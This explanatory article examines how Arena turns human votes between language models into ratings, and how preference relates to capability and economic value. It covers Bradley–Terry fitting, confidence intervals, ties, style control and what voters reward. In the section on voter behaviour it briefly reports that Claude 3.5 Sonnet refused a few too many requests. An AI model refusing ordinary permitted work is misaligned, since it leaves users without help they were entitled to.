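# Human preference ratings of language models and what they say about capability and economic value

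## Preference, capability and value as three measures of a language model

Arena is a public website where people compare answers from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a ranking, which the companies that build the models cite widely. The site opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026.

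*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper in which the site's founders set out their method, reproduces one of these comparisons. A visitor had pasted in a multiple-choice question asking what the change between the haploid and diploid forms of plants is called. One answer gave only the correct option, "an alternation of generations". The other gave the same option, then spent two paragraphs explaining the terms and why the remaining options were wrong. The visitor could vote for either answer, declare a tie or mark both as bad, and would see the models' names only after voting. GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's best model, wrote the short answer, and Llama-2-13B-chat, a much smaller model from Meta, wrote the long one. Chiang and colleagues present this as a case with no right winner. A student hurrying through a worksheet would probably prefer the short answer, while one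 revising for an exam might well want the explanation.

### How a battle works, and why the method arose

Arena calls each such comparison a battle. Visitors may write anything, in any language, and may keep talking to both models until one seems better. After every vote the site draws a new pair. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts toward the ranking only if the voter cast it while the models were still anonymous. Votes cast in another mode, where visitors choose the two models themselves, do not count. The founders also used a keyword filter to discard conversations that named a model or its maker.

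Many battles end without a winner. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) covers 128,317 English-language battles from the summer of 2024 and the spring and summer of 2025. Voters chose the left answer in 34% of them and the right answer in 35%. They declared a tie in 17% and rejected both answers in 15%.

Chatbot Arena's founders asked people to compare answers rather than score them because it is hard to get a large crowd of strangers to apply one marking scheme. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng et al., 2023), the blog post that launched the site, describes new models appearing every week in early 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, with no good way to tell which were better. The founders relied on human judges because most requests to a chatbot are open-ended. A travel plan or a condolence letter has no answer key, and it was hard to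 write a program to grade one. The standard tests of the day were cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they mostly asked academic questions with fixed answers and left out much of what people were using chatbots for.

Fixed tests had another weakness, which researchers call contamination. Their questions and answers tend to end up online, and developers train models on text from the web, so a later model may have already been trained on the answers when it is tested. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Arena, gave contamination as its first reason why the field needed another evaluation. Visitors to Arena write new prompts every day, so a developer cannot simply collect the questions in advance. Arena's founders still saw a use for fixed tests. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues argued that preference-based evaluations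 and traditional benchmarks complement each other.

The site collected about 4,700 votes on nine models in its first week. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people. On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes and 427 models, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place. All nine original models are still listed, six of them in the bottom six places. Arena now runs separate leaderboards for images, video, web search and other uses, but the text leaderboard is the oldest.

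### Three quantities

In a battle, one person writes a prompt, reads two answers and votes for the one they like better. The vote records a preference formed before anybody has acted on the answer, and usually before anybody has checked it.

Capability is whether, and how reliably, a model can complete tasks such as getting a calculation right, fixing a faulty program or finding the relevant clause in a contract. It describes performance across many tasks, whereas a vote compares only two answers, and a strong model will sometimes give the worse one.

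Economic value is what the use of a model is worth in money to a particular person or company. A user gains saved time or a better result and loses whatever a bad answer costs them. A company that pays for a model to answer customer emails cares about the wages it saves and the complaints it avoids. The developer earns its revenue minus the cost of running the model, and has to recover its training costs from what remains. These amounts can differ enormously for the same model. A free chatbot may be worth a lot to its users while its developer loses money on every answer.

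The three measures can differ even on a simple question. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI models and is a harsh critic of Arena, describes a battle about cake pans. One answer claimed that a round 9-inch pan is the same size as a rectangular pan of 9 by 13 inches. The other correctly explained that they differ. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so batter meant for the rectangular pan would be almost twice as deep in the round one. The voter chose the wrong answer, which Surge AI attributes to its more confident look. Preference therefore favored the answer that showed less capability. The answer's value depends on how the voter used it, since the error did no harm if they were merely curious but wasted ingredients and an afternoon if they baked the cake. Surge AI picked this case to make a point, so it doesn't show how common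 the problem is.

When a conversation is not about facts, what the person prefers may be the best available evidence of quality, rather than just a poor measure of capability. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a fact-check of a small sample of conversations with language models, and most of them were not about facts. People wanted recipes or places to visit, talked about their feelings, or asked about politics and morals. The check also found two users who picked the answer with the most mistakes, and another who had asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded the accurate replies as propaganda. That last user disagreed with the facts rather than overlooking an error, so a more careful reading would not have changed the vote.

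Some of the people who run and study preference rankings also distinguish preference from capability. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on Compar:IA, a government-backed French site that ranks models by users' votes, describes the site's ranking as a measure of human preference, not a direct measure of factual accuracy or technical capability. Compar:IA describes its ranking in similar terms. For each battle, Fradkin and colleagues separately record the vote, an accuracy score from 0 to 10 for each answer, and a measure of each model's general ability from tests independent of the battle.

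### Benchmarks and capability indexes

A benchmark is a test made up of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the independent model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists nine benchmarks that the firm currently uses. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a model has to complete 66 tasks by typing commands into a computer, and automated checks determine whether each result passes. AA-Omniscience consists of 3,000 factual questions, and a model earns credit for correct answers and for not making something up when it doesn't know.

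Any single benchmark covers a narrow range of skills, and it stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average of its nine, with a quarter of the weight each for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The research organization Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it compares to an IQ test, and in Epoch AI's *Overview* the count of component benchmarks is 41. Few models have taken all of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gets around this with a technique from educational testing, which estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together:

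expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 145.4 and an α of 0.21, a model at 150 on the index should score 72%. Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the difference between two models' index values is meaningful.

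Epoch AI's index leaves out leaderboards that report chess-style ratings, because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. Shared votes therefore cannot explain any agreement between its rankings and Arena's. The Artificial Analysis index is less clearly separate from preference ratings. Its test of office work, which carries 15% of the total weight, relies partly on pairwise comparisons of how thorough the analysis is and how professional the result looks. Language models rather than people make those comparisons, but the score still includes something close to a preference.

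### Pre-training and post-training

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, and it gains most of its knowledge of language and the world. Pre-training has traditionally used most of the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training requires), and compute accounts for much of the cost.

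A model fresh from pre-training continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good conversations and set it tasks in mathematics or programming where software can check the result. They also train it on human feedback, usually with a procedure much like Arena's. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Arena can also contribute to training directly. According to its *How It Works* page, the company shares some of its visitors' feedback with developers.

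Arena's first leaderboard gives an idea of how much post-training alone can raise a model's rating. LLaMA-13B, a pre-trained model from Meta, was rated 932 and came eighth out of nine. Vicuna-13B, the same model with further training on conversations that users had shared, came first with 1,169. Its developers did not repeat the expensive pre-training, so a higher rating does not by itself show that a developer spent more compute on the underlying model.

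### Tokens and what an answer costs

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at roughly three-quarters of an English word. Developers who sell access to a model usually charge more per million output tokens than per million input tokens. Many current models also work through a problem in hidden reasoning tokens before they answer, and OpenAI bills these tokens as output.

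Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, a 200-token question and an 800-token visible answer cost a little over three cents. If the model first produces 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, the exchange costs about 23 cents. That is probably close to ordinary use at the highest setting, for which Arena lists a median cost of 24 cents per task.

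To make models easier to compare, Arena and others publish a blended price, which averages the input and output prices in a fixed ratio. Arena's figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is $32 per million tokens, which corresponds to three parts output and one part input. Reversing the ratio would give $16, so blended prices from different publishers may not be comparable. A lower price per token also does not guarantee a lower bill, because some models use far more tokens than others. On Arena's list, Gemini 4 Neon has a blended price of $6 and Gemini 4 Argon $8, but at the settings listed the median task costs 8 cents with Neon and 3 cents with Argon.

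Price also differs from value. If a customer pays 24 cents for an answer, we can infer that they expected it to be worth at least that much to them, but it might have been worth 25 cents or several hundred dollars.

### What the evidence has to settle

Suppose a developer spends heavily on training, and its next model gains 30 points on Arena. The leaderboard alone cannot show whether the money was well spent. That depends on how many more battles a model wins with 30 extra points and whether the gain could be chance. It also depends on whether voters responded to better content or to longer answers with more headings and bold type, and on whether the developer improved the model in general or only tuned it for the kind of person who votes on Arena.

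If the gain is real, it is still unclear whether models that people prefer also score higher on benchmarks, and whether either measure predicts good work on the tasks that employers pay for. The developer's financial return depends on whether customers switch to the preferred model or pay more for it, and whether the extra income covers the cost of training before a competitor catches up.

Preference, capability and economic value do not necessarily rise together. People pay for things they enjoy, so a model that is more pleasant to use could earn back its cost without being more capable. A very capable model could also lose money if cheaper ones are good enough for most buyers. Even a precise measure of how closely preference follows capability would therefore not establish a model's economic value. That requires evidence on prices, which models customers choose, and willingness to pay,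 which is the most a person would pay for a product.

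## How votes become ratings, and what a gap in points means

Arena computes its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things that judges compare two at a time. It gives each competitor a single number, its strength, and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths. For language models A and B with strengths θA and θB,

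P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θA − θB)))

Two models of equal strength each win half the time. A model stronger by 1 should win 73% of battles, and one stronger by 2 should win 88%. The formula is easier to use as odds. The odds that A beats B are e^(θA − θB), so odds multiply along a chain of opponents. If A beats B at 3 to 2 and B beats C at 3 to 2, A should beat C at 9 to 4, which is 69%.

### From votes to strengths

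Nobody can observe a strength directly, so Arena works backward from the votes. It looks for the set of strengths that would have made the recorded votes most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. For each battle, let p be the probability that the formula gives to a win for the left-hand model, and let y be 1 if that model won and 0 if it lost. The best strengths maximize a sum over all battles:

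log-likelihood = Σ [ y · log(p) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 battles against B. The sum is largest when p is 0.6, which puts A's strength above B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If B also wins 60 of 100 battles against C, the fit puts A 0.81 above C and predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, even if the data include no battles between A and C.

Arena relies heavily on this kind of inference. Its 427 text models form 90,951 possible pairs, so 9.2 million votes average only about 100 per pair, and many pairs have probably never been compared directly.

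Some pairs of models also meet far more often than others, because Arena shows new and leading models more frequently. The founders' *Chatbot Arena* paper corrects for this by dividing each battle's weight by the probability that the site would draw that pair. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has used an improved version of this reweighting since July 2025, which makes the margins of error somewhat wider.

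### The 400-point scale

The fitted strengths are small numbers such as 0.41. Arena stretches them onto the scale that chess players use:

rating = constant + (400 / ln 10) × θ

One unit of strength becomes about 174 points, and the predictions stay the same. Written in points, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(RA − RB) / 400))

A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. In general, the higher-rated model's expected share of wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400)). On 22 November 2026, Arena rated Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1,502. That 25-point gap gives 0.536, so Carbon should win about 54 of every 100 battles between them. A 100-point gap implies 64 wins in 100. Between closely matched models, seven points add about one percentage point to the expected win rate, so Carbon's lead over second-placed Gemini 4 Argon, at 1,520, implies 51 wins in 100.

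These wins include half of the ties. The original Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for ties, so Arena counts each one as half a win and half a loss, which amounts to setting y to ½. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which applied Arena's method to chatbots trained by AI agents, also counted a "both are bad" vote as ½. If 25 of 100 battles had no winner, 54% would mean roughly 41 wins for Carbon and 34 for Fable 5.2. The same paper notes that Arena's default ratings have included style control since May 2025, so the 54% strictly applies to two answers of similar length and formatting.

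Counting ties narrows the gaps between ratings, because each tie moves the win rate between two models toward 50%. In a slightly earlier version of the leaderboard, Arena ranked a Google model first at 1,526 and an Anthropic model seventh at 1,502, a gap of 24 points. With ties left out, Arena rated the same two models 1,550 and 1,520, a gap of 30 points.

### How this differs from chess Elo

Many people call Arena's numbers Elo scores, after Arpad Elo, whose system ranks chess players. Elo's formula for the chance of winning is the same as the one above, but a chess federation adjusts both players' ratings after each game:

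new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

K sets how far one game can move a rating. With K at 32, a common value in chess, a single vote for Fable 5.2 over Carbon would raise Fable 5.2's rating by about 17 points and lower Carbon's by the same amount. Fable 5.2 would then lead by nine points. Recent games count for more under this system, and the same votes in a different order give different ratings.

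A running score suits chess, where players improve and decline. Arena also started with Elo, but its ratings jumped around too much, and for a while the founders averaged the results of 1,000 random orderings of the votes. In December 2023 they switched to fitting all the votes at once. Their *Chatbot Arena* update explains that the site has a record of every battle and that most models do not change after release, so the order of the battles should not matter. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, add that the score from all the votes converges on a model's true strength, if one exists, but the running score does not.

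### How many votes a gap needs

Arena used to measure the uncertainty in its ratings with the bootstrap. In this method, a computer draws battles at random from the record, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new set is as large as the original. It then refits the ratings to the new set and repeats the process many times. *RSI Arena* uses 1,000 repetitions. The middle 95% of a model's refitted ratings form its confidence interval. In July 2025 Arena replaced the bootstrap with a formula that gives almost the same intervals with far less computing. The formula is part of LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboards.

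In that slightly earlier version of the leaderboard, the top model had 1,526 points with an interval of ±10, based on 4,273 votes. The second had 1,522 ± 5, based on 20,779 votes. Halving an interval takes about four times as many votes. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. At that minimum, the interval would be about ±20 points, as large as the gap between first and fifth place on 22 November.

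For this reason Arena has published a range of possible ranks beside each rank since November 2025, when the company was called LMArena. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of rivals whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of rivals whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. The two leading Google models had a range of 1 to 3, and the Meta model in third place had a range of 1 to 8.

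We can also ask how many votes it would take to separate two models that only played each other. By the usual convention, a test should raise a false alarm 5% of the time when the models are equal and detect a real difference 80% of the time (its power). If the better model wins a share p of the decisive votes, the number needed is roughly

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

| Gap in points | Share of decisive votes | Decisive votes needed |
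|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51.0% | about 19,300 |
| 25 | 53.6% | about 1,500 |
| 35 | 55.0% | about 780 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 100 |

The table assumes no ties. If a quarter of battles were ties, a 25-point gap on Arena's scale would mean that the better model won about 55% of the decisive votes. Detecting that gap would take around 850 decisive votes, or about 1,140 battles.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, give a lower figure of 617 for the 55% case because they test only whether one particular model is better. Their figure rises to 1,012 when 39% of comparisons end in a tie. They studied evaluations judged by a language model, but the arithmetic is the same for human votes.

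### What a rating leaves out

A rating of 1,527 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction, so Arena has to choose where to anchor the scale. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that Arena did this by holding one older model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, at 1,114. No point on the scale, including zero, marks a model as useless or satisfactory.

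Voters can say that both answers are bad, but the rating counts that vote as half a win for each model, so it loses the information that neither answer was good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. People had become harder to please, but they had not changed their minds about which model was better, since the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

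The increase also appeared among voters whom Chen and colleagues could follow over time by their network addresses, so changes in who was voting do not fully explain it. They estimate that a typical model of August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical model of May 2023. But across the whole site, voters rejected both answers about as often at the end as at the beginning. Ratings can therefore rise a lot without a fall in the share of battles where voters find neither answer acceptable.

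Voters' rising standards can shrink the rating gap between two unchanged models. Suppose the better model wins 60% of decisive votes, and 17% of all votes are ordinary ties. If "both are bad" votes rise from 15.5% to 23.3% of all votes, the fitted gap falls from about 47 points to 42.

A vote shows which answer someone preferred but not how much better it was, and this is the most serious omission for anyone interested in economic value. Suppose a company tests models A and B on 100 customer questions. A wins 60 times because its wording is a little nicer, which the company values at 5 cents an answer. B wins 38 times for equally trivial reasons. B wins the other two because A promised a refund that the company does not owe, and each of those mistakes costs $200.

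A wins 60% of the votes and rates about 70 points above B. A's better wording is worth $3.00 in total and B's is worth $1.90, which puts A ahead by $1.10, but A's two mistakes cost $400. The company would be almost $4 per question better off with B. A would be the better choice only if each mistake cost less than 55 cents. The numbers are invented and rest on the generous assumption that voters noticed both mistakes.

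A wide gap can be misleading in the same way, because it measures how consistently people prefer one model, which may have little to do with how strongly they prefer it. If nine people in ten slightly prefer one model's greeting and the answers are otherwise identical, that model will lead by about 380 points.

Arena could collect more than which answer a voter prefers. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had their judge models distinguish slight wins from clear ones, and found that a test using those margins needed about 930 comparisons, compared with 1,143 for a plain count of wins. This extra information would make the ranking more efficient, but it would not measure how much a mistake matters, since a voter can be certain that one joke is funnier than another even when the choice has no consequences.

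### Assumptions that can fail

The confidence intervals that Arena's founders chose remain valid even if the Bradley–Terry formula is not exactly right. But the rating then describes a model's average record against the pool and may predict particular match-ups badly.

Each model has a single strength for every kind of prompt, so the gap between two models depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose that model A wins 65% of battles about programming and 45% of battles about writing. If the prompts are split equally, A wins 55% overall and leads by 35 points. If 80% of the prompts are about writing, A wins 49% and trails by seven points. The mix on Arena changes over time. Since March 2026 the site has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and it began counting those votes in May. These battles contain longer and harder prompts and more programming. Voters in these battles also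 favored the model on the left, and models from the same company as the one that had answered earlier in the chat, so Arena added terms to the fit to remove both effects. Arena also publishes separate rankings for categories such as coding, which help users whose needs differ from the average.

The formula also assumes transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A group of voters can violate this even if each voter is consistent. If a third of voters rank the models A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the vote. The Bradley–Terry model would rate all three equal and predict 50% for every pair. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite studies in which transitivity failed, but the judges in those studies were language models, so the results are weaker evidence about human voters.

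Opponents have to stay the same as well. In 2023 Arena's founders found that the March version of GPT-4 was rated 1,201 and the June version only 1,152. Users might have preferred the older version, or the gap might have arisen because the site retired that version when the new one arrived, so the two faced different opponents and perhaps different voters. The founders brought the older version back, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well. Arena continues to retire models, and reweighting old votes can't supply new ones for a retired model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists these retirements as one cause of unreliable rankings. Companies can also alter a model on their own servers without telling anyone.

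Arena treats a tie as evidence that two models are equally strong. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, suspected that ties depended more on the prompt than on the models' relative strength. They went through three sets of Arena battles in order and predicted each result, including ties, from the ratings so far. Their predictions were 0.5% to 3% more accurate, in relative terms, when they didn't update the ratings after ties. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen battles gave no such gain.

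Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 prompts for difficulty and objectivity. Ties were 37% more likely than average on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but almost no more likely when the two models had close ratings. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both say Paris, and we learn very little about either from the tie. The improvement in accuracy is too small to discredit the ratings, but it suggests that Arena gives ties too much weight.

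### How few votes can change first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues tested how many votes they would have to delete to change the order at the top of Arena's leaderboard. They took 57,477 votes that Arena had released, estimated the influence of each one, deleted the most influential and refitted the ratings. Deleting two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Those votes were its losses to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large influence on the ratings because the fit penalizes results that the ratings make very unlikely. Changing the order at the top required deleting 28 of 29,845 votes on Arena's leaderboard for questions about images, and 61 of 24,469 on the one for web search.

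The method picks the votes that matter most, and deleting two at random would almost never have this effect. In the same check on professional basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change which team came first. The result therefore largely shows that the top two models were nearly equal, which confidence intervals are meant to reveal. On some leaderboards, however, the intervals indicated a single leader, yet deleting a small fraction of the votes was enough that it no longer held first place alone.

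The MT-bench ranking, based on expert judgments of answers to 80 prepared questions, was much harder to overturn. Overturning it required deleting 92 of 3,355 judgments. Huang, Shen and colleagues think the expert judges and careful questions may explain this. But MT-bench compared only six models, and the researchers also found that rankings are harder to overturn when the gaps between models are wider, so a larger lead may be part of the reason.

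On the recent leaderboard, the top model had 4,273 votes and led by four points. By a rough calculation, deleting one of its wins over an evenly matched opponent would lower its rating by about 0.08 points, so erasing the lead would take around 50 well-chosen deletions. Erasing a 25-point lead would take about 300.

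## What voters reward and how much they differ

A precise rating shows which model voters prefer but not why. In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI, placed near the top of Arena's leaderboard, above models that most people in the field thought were better. The Interconnects newsletter article *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* looked through GPT-4o-mini's battles, particularly those against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, and Claude refused a few too many requests. A refusal is a failing for somebody who wanted an answer, while line breaks look more like presentation, but a single rating combines the two.

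### Taking style out of the rating

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control. It adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θA − θB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature: length in tokens, or the number of lists, headers or bold passages. LMSYS calculates it as

z = normalized (featureA − featureB) / (featureA + featureB)

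Dividing the difference by the sum makes it relative. Before normalization, answers of 520 and 500 tokens get a value of 0.02, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens get 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. Each γ measures how strongly that feature moves the vote and is estimated together with the models' strengths.

LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If a normalized unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than its rival would win 56% of battles between equally strong models. A model whose answers were always that much longer would gain 43 points, while an extra unit of bold text would add about three. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 and the one for bold text to 0.056, presumably because longer answers contain more formatting.

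With all four terms in place, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth to 11th and Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell from sixth to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to tenth, and the top model stayed first. Arena has used style control in its default text ratings since May 2025, but in August 2025 it went back to the ordinary formula for its web search leaderboard after noticing that style affected votes differently there. For ordinary chat, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the style coefficients have been fairly stable over time.

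These four features leave out tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of battles. That figure isn't adjusted for which models wrote the answers, so it exaggerates the effect of tone if stronger models also tend to be more cheerful. Once the formula included model strength, answer length and formatting, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.03, compared with 0.24 for length. Even so, when they controlled for tone and emoji as well as formatting, Claude 3.7 rose noticeably and xAI's Grok-3 dropped.

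### When formatting is part of the answer

Good formatting can make an answer better. Someone comparing five phones on price, battery life and screen size will get more from a table than from five paragraphs. Tone can also be part of what the user wants. Very negative answers beat neutral ones in 54% of battles, which Chen, Chiang and colleagues attribute to requests such as "roast me", which ask for an insult. A correction that treats layout and tone as irrelevant to quality can therefore remove credit that a model earned.

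The same problem affects length. The formula can separate length from strength because each model writes answers of different lengths to different prompts. If a model wins more often when its answers are longer, the formula attributes those wins to length, even if the longer answers also contained more useful material. LMSYS acknowledges this and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Style control deducts 43 points from a model whose answers are usually one unit longer. If half of the length effect came from better content, that deduction would be about 22 points too large.

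Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) makes one correction that seems reasonable and another that probably goes too far. Scale AI, which sells training data and model evaluations, runs a rival leaderboard where people compare answers during their ordinary chats. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text there, while other models returned formatted text. Controlling for formatting moved o3 from ninth to fifth, which seems reasonable because a customer could fix the formatting with a line of instructions.

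People on Scale AI's site also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects users saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. Controlling for loading time dropped the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering from second place to seventh. But on difficult prompts, the Claude models that reasoned first did better than the same models without the extra reasoning, so some of the wins that Scale AI attributed to slowness probably came from better answers.

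Showing voters the same content in two layouts would settle much of this, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials. Without such trials, which rating is more useful depends on how the model will be used. A company that puts a model's output into its own template gains nothing from headings and bold type, so the style-controlled rating suits it better. Someone choosing a chatbot to read every day will see its formatting too, so the uncorrected rating may better predict their satisfaction.

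### How accuracy and style affect a vote

Fradkin and colleagues addressed part of the problem by measuring accuracy as well as style. The battles in their study involve 105 models, none released after July 2025. They fitted a model of choice to 90% of the battles and used the rest to check its predictions. The model gives each answer a utility, which is how much a particular person likes it:

U = β·x + μ·w + δ − a·L(s) + c·r + ε

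x stands for thirteen features of the answer, such as its length and whether it contains tables, emoji or links, and β is how much the person cares about each. w stands for three attributes of the language model, which are its benchmark score, how much text it can take in, and whether it reasons before answering. μ is the person's taste for these attributes. Each language model also has a constant, δ, for anything else that makes its answers popular or unpopular. L(s) is the utility lost when the accuracy score s falls short of 10, and a is how much the person minds inaccuracy. The last two terms are a small effect of appearing on the right (r is 1 for that answer and 0 for the other) and random variation, ε.

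A voter picks the left answer, the right answer or "both are bad", whichever has the highest utility. Among voters who pick an answer, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance that they choose A over B, with the non-random part of each answer's utility in place of the model's strength. This utility, unlike a model's strength, depends on the answer, the prompt and the person. The weights β, μ and a can differ between people and prompts, so the study estimates both the average taste and how widely tastes vary. El Hadi Caoui built a similar demand model from Arena votes to study what consumers have gained from better language models.

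Fradkin and colleagues used a language model as a judge to score 256,634 answers for accuracy. They chose GLM 5.2 because it was cheap, and told it to ignore style, length and tone. An answer scores 10 if every checkable claim is correct, and 6 or 7 if it contains a minor error or an unsupported claim. One answer about China's college entrance exam scored 5. It said the exam usually takes place on the last weekend of June, then gave the correct dates of 7 and 8 June for two particular years. For creative prompts with nothing to check, the judge scored consistency and whether the answer followed the instructions.

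The table shows how the average voter would choose between two answers that differ in only one respect. The last column is the standard deviation of the effect across voters.

| Difference between the answers | Average effect on utility | Predicted wins | Spread across voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 instead of 3 | 1.01 | 73% | 0.82 |
| Accuracy of 10 instead of 7 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.23 |
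| One standard deviation longer | 0.39 | 60% | 0.30 |
| Contains a table | 0.16 | 54% | 0.78 |
| Contains emoji | 0.10 | 52% | 0.99 |
| One standard deviation more bold text | 0.06 | 51% | 0.26 |
| Contains a link | −0.06 | 49% | 1.5 |
| Tentative wording | −0.10 | 48% | 0.30 |

Accuracy has the largest effect on votes, but mostly when an answer is badly wrong. Voters are much less sensitive to the difference between a perfect answer and one with a minor flaw. Making an answer one standard deviation longer, which roughly triples the number of tokens, slightly more than makes up for such a flaw. The estimates imply that the average voter would choose the longer answer with a score of 7 over the shorter one with a score of 10 about 52% of the time.

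Longer answers still win 60% of the time when the accuracy scores are equal, so accuracy alone does not explain their popularity. But the judge didn't score completeness or helpfulness, and a long answer may be more useful than an equally correct short one. Style control could therefore be removing something of value.

### How far tastes differ

Voters agree fairly well about length, with only 9% preferring shorter answers, but they disagree much more about other features. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 46% of voters dislike emoji and 42% prefer answers without tables. Links have almost no effect on average because about half of voters like them and the other half do not. An average close to zero, like the one Chen, Chiang and colleagues found for emoji, can result from strong preferences in opposite directions.

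People also seem to differ in how much they care about accuracy. In the main estimates, 16% of voters give it no weight, but this result depends on assuming that nobody prefers less accurate answers. A version without that assumption, in which 10% of voters mildly prefer less accurate answers, fits the votes about equally well. A third version, which sorts voters into three groups, fits better than either. In that version, 35% of voters put almost no weight on accuracy, 48% put about a fifth of the average weight on it, and 17% put 5.3 times the average. The last group would then account for about nine-tenths of the total weight voters put on accuracy.

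Some of this variation may come from mistakes by the LLM judge, since a careful voter who disagrees with a wrong accuracy score looks like someone who ignores accuracy. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the first on whether an answer's accuracy was low, middling or high 81% of the time, but on only 46% of the answers the first judge rated middling. Noise in a measure usually makes its effect look smaller than it is. This affects the accuracy scores more than style measures such as table and word counts, which software can calculate exactly, so the study probably understates how much voters care about accuracy compared with style.

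The judge itself may also favor answers that look good. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that the preferences of LLM judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of quality. Those judges were choosing the better answer overall, and style can influence that choice more than it can influence a judgment about accuracy. In Fradkin and colleagues' check, disagreements between the two judges were not significantly linked to length, tables or emoji. Still, two language models could make the same mistake, and no human experts checked the scores.

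What voters reward also depends on the prompt. On prompts whose winning answers tend to be long and heavily formatted, voters penalized inaccuracy less. The expected share of wins for a perfectly accurate answer against one that scored 7 for accuracy fell from 57% to 54%. On other prompts, voters especially favored long answers.

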